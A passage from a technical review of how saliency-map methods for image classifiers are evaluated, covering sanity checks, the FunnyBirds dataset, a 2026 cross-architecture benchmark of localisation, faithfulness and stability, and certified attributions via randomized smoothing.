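The signed maps rank the two pixels in opposite orders. Both absolute maps rank the first pixel higher because it is ten times as bright. The check therefore puts any method that multiplies by the image at a disadvantage when it uses absolute values.

The dataset also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) designed its own tasks for the check, and both raw gradients and guided backpropagation passed.

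A method may depend on a network's trained weights even if its map looks similar after those weights are randomised. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) as probability distributions over routes from the output back to the pixels. The distributions for trained and randomised networks differed even where the maps looked alike. This comparison requires a backward pass through the network, so it doesn't extend to occlusion or LIME.

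Passing the check is also weak evidence of faithfulness, since a method that used the weights only to generate random numbers would pass. Occlusion and LIME use only the network's outputs, so their maps will usually change if new weights change those outputs, but such a change is little evidence that the maps explain the trained network well.

### Images with known answers

Researchers who construct their own images can control which parts determine the label. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used images containing a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label.

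FunnyBirds, a 2023 dataset by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, consists of computer-generated birds built from separate parts. A program can redraw a bird without its beak, so a researcher can measure the beak's effect without covering it with a grey patch.

This avoids unnatural replacements but still requires a definition of importance. Suppose a network can recognise a bird from either its beak or its wings alone, and both are visible. Removing only one part does not change the result, so a benchmark that measures importance by removing one part at a time would favour occlusion over a method that divides the credit between them. A benchmark that removed both parts together would count them as important and favour the other method. A ranking from simple drawings may also not apply to photographs, where objects and backgrounds are harder to separate.

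### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues note that ROAR covered only gradient-based methods on convolutional networks and that FunnyBirds used synthetic images. Their August 2026 preprint, *Does Explainability Transfer?*, evaluates 13 methods on eight pretrained networks using 1,000 real photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines. The methods cover all four families but do not include learned masks.

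One of their tests was the Pointing Game, which checks whether the map's highest point falls inside the box around the object. A random point scores about 0.6 because the boxes are large and usually central. The table shows seven of the methods on four of the networks. ResNet-50 is convolutional, and the other three are transformers of different designs.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
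|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| IG | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

On ResNet-50, IG, occlusion and LIME score within 0.03 of one another. On ViT-B/16, they range from 0.64 to 0.87, and IG is barely better than a random point. Methods within one family can differ almost as much. On ViT-B/16, SmoothGrad beats the raw gradient by 0.20, while LIME and IG differ by 0.23.

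Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods separately on each network and computed the correlation between every pair of rankings. The correlations averaged 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the correlation was only 0.17. Near-ties probably lower these figures, because eight of the 11 methods that work on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92 there, so small differences decide much of their order.

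The Pointing Game measures localisation, the agreement between a map and an object, rather than faithfulness. A map that always marked the centre of the photograph would often succeed. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that evaluations based only on localisation don't necessarily reflect how the network classifies.

The Pointing Game is lenient even as a test of localisation. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of each map's total attribution that lies inside the object's exact outline. A random map scores 0.18 on this measure, and no method exceeded 0.60. Grad-CAM on Swin-B scored 1.00 in the Pointing Game but 0.51 on this measure, and the raw gradient scored 0.44 on ResNet-50 but only 0.30 on ViT-B/16. They did not compute this score for IG, occlusion, RISE or LIME, so the stricter test can't compare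 the four families.

### Why the faithfulness scores were uninformative

The benchmark also includes faithfulness correlation. *H-Sets* (2026) describes this measure as repeatedly replacing a random set of pixels and correlating the set's average attribution with the resulting change in the logit. If the score is linear and the replacement pixels are black, gradient times input gets a correlation of 1.

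In the benchmark, every method's average on every network lay between −0.072 and 0.085. A statistical test could not reject the hypothesis that all the methods perform equally well (p = 0.57). The settings probably contributed to this. Each trial changed 224 of the 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent of the image, and each correlation came from only 20 trials. For 20 pairs of unrelated numbers, the standard deviation of the correlation is about

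$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{19}} \approx 0.23.$$

The correlations in the benchmark had standard deviations of roughly 0.22 to 0.25 across images, so they look similar to chance. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings.

Another measure, the faithfulness estimate, removes pixels in larger steps. It gave slightly clearer differences between methods, but they were inconsistent. LIME scored 0.015 on ResNet-50 and −0.248 on Swin-B, while the raw gradient scored 0.138 and 0.159. The differences narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests.

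Both measures used absolute attributions, which is a problem for methods whose signs carry information. For the three-pixel classifier, gradient times input, IG and occlusion give (0.8, 1, −1). Taking absolute values turns this into (0.8, 1, 1), so the third pixel ties for the highest attribution even though removing it raises the score. The benchmark's processing can therefore make a correct map look unfaithful.

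Other researchers adapt the test to the type of map. *NObSP* (2026) evaluates coarse maps by removing whole regions, because changing individual pixels doesn't suit such maps. It argues that no single metric is neutral across families, so it reports several.

### Stability and the limits of the benchmark

To measure stability, Nishankar and colleagues slightly altered each photograph three times and recorded how much the map changed. Lower values mean more stable maps.

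| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| IG | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| Occlusion | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| RISE | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| LIME | 1.31 | 1.68 |

RISE had the best average rank across the networks and was significantly more stable than LIME. Some of LIME's instability may come from its random sampling.

A map that never changed would get a perfect stability score, however little it explained. Attention rollout, which traces how a transformer combines its patches, scored 0.09 on ViT-B/16, but its maps were nearly flat. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) warn that stability tests can also penalise an attribution method for a weakness of the network. If a small alteration to an image changes the network's behaviour, a faithful map should change too. They criticise existing tests for largely ignoring differences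 in the network's outputs, and propose a new definition of which images count as similar.

The benchmark has other limits. All the results come from one random seed. The networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so differences between them may reflect size as well as architecture. SmoothGrad took 20.9 milliseconds per map and the raw gradient took 31.9, which is anomalous because SmoothGrad has to compute several gradients.

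The sample may also be smaller than stated. All 33 Pointing Game scores for the networks PVT-v2, MobileViT and EfficientViT-B1 are even hundredths, such as 0.62 and 0.88. This would always happen with 50 photographs but very rarely with 1,000. With 50 photographs, a score near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.06 instead of 0.01, so many of the smaller differences between methods could be due to chance.

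### Certified attributions

Measuring stability on a few altered photographs can miss the alteration that changes the map most. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, developed a method that guarantees stability for individual pixels:

1. Turn the map into zeros and ones by marking the top $K$% of pixels as important.
2. Repeat this for 100 copies of the photograph with random noise added.
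3. Certify a pixel as important or unimportant if statistical evidence shows that it gets the same label in more than 75% of noisy copies. Otherwise, give no answer.

A pixel that ranks in the top $K$% in 99 of the 100 copies can be certified as important, while one that does so in 60 copies can't. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the required proportion is $\tau$, the certified labels stay the same for every change to the image smaller than

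$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. $R$ limits the total Euclidean size of the change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers, each can change by only about 0.00026, less than a tenth of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence, but it applies to the labels averaged over noise and not to the original map.

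Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods, including raw gradients, IG, occlusion and RISE but not LIME, on five ImageNet networks. They used 100 photographs that two of the networks classified confidently. With ResNet-18 and maps computed at the pixels, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels, followed by LRP, while raw gradients and IG had almost none. Occlusion did well only when applied to the network's final spatial layer, so perturbation methods in general did not share RISE's advantage.

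To test localisation, they placed four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and measured the share of certified important pixels that fell in the correct quarter. Raw gradients and IG scored among the highest on some networks, even though almost none of their pixels were certified. The score does not depend on how many pixels are certified important. A map with ten such pixels, all in the correct quarter, scores 1, while a map with 4,500 of 5,000 in the correct quarter scores 0.9.

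Anani and colleagues measured faithfulness by setting the certified important pixels to zero, starting with the most important. On ResNet-18, confidence fell most steeply for RISE and LRP. The researchers concluded that these two methods offer the best balance of stability, localisation and faithfulness.

The faithfulness result favours RISE for two reasons that have little to do with how well it explains the network. First, RISE sets pixels to zero when it makes its maps, just as the test does when it deletes them. Second, the test deletes few pixels for a method with few certified pixels, which can limit the fall in confidence even if those pixels matter.

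At the final layer, raw gradients produced an almost constant grid pattern that located the correct photograph no better than chance. Deleting that pattern still made the network's confidence fall steeply. Anani and colleagues suspect that the deletion disrupted the network without removing relevant evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned that these two effects could be confused.
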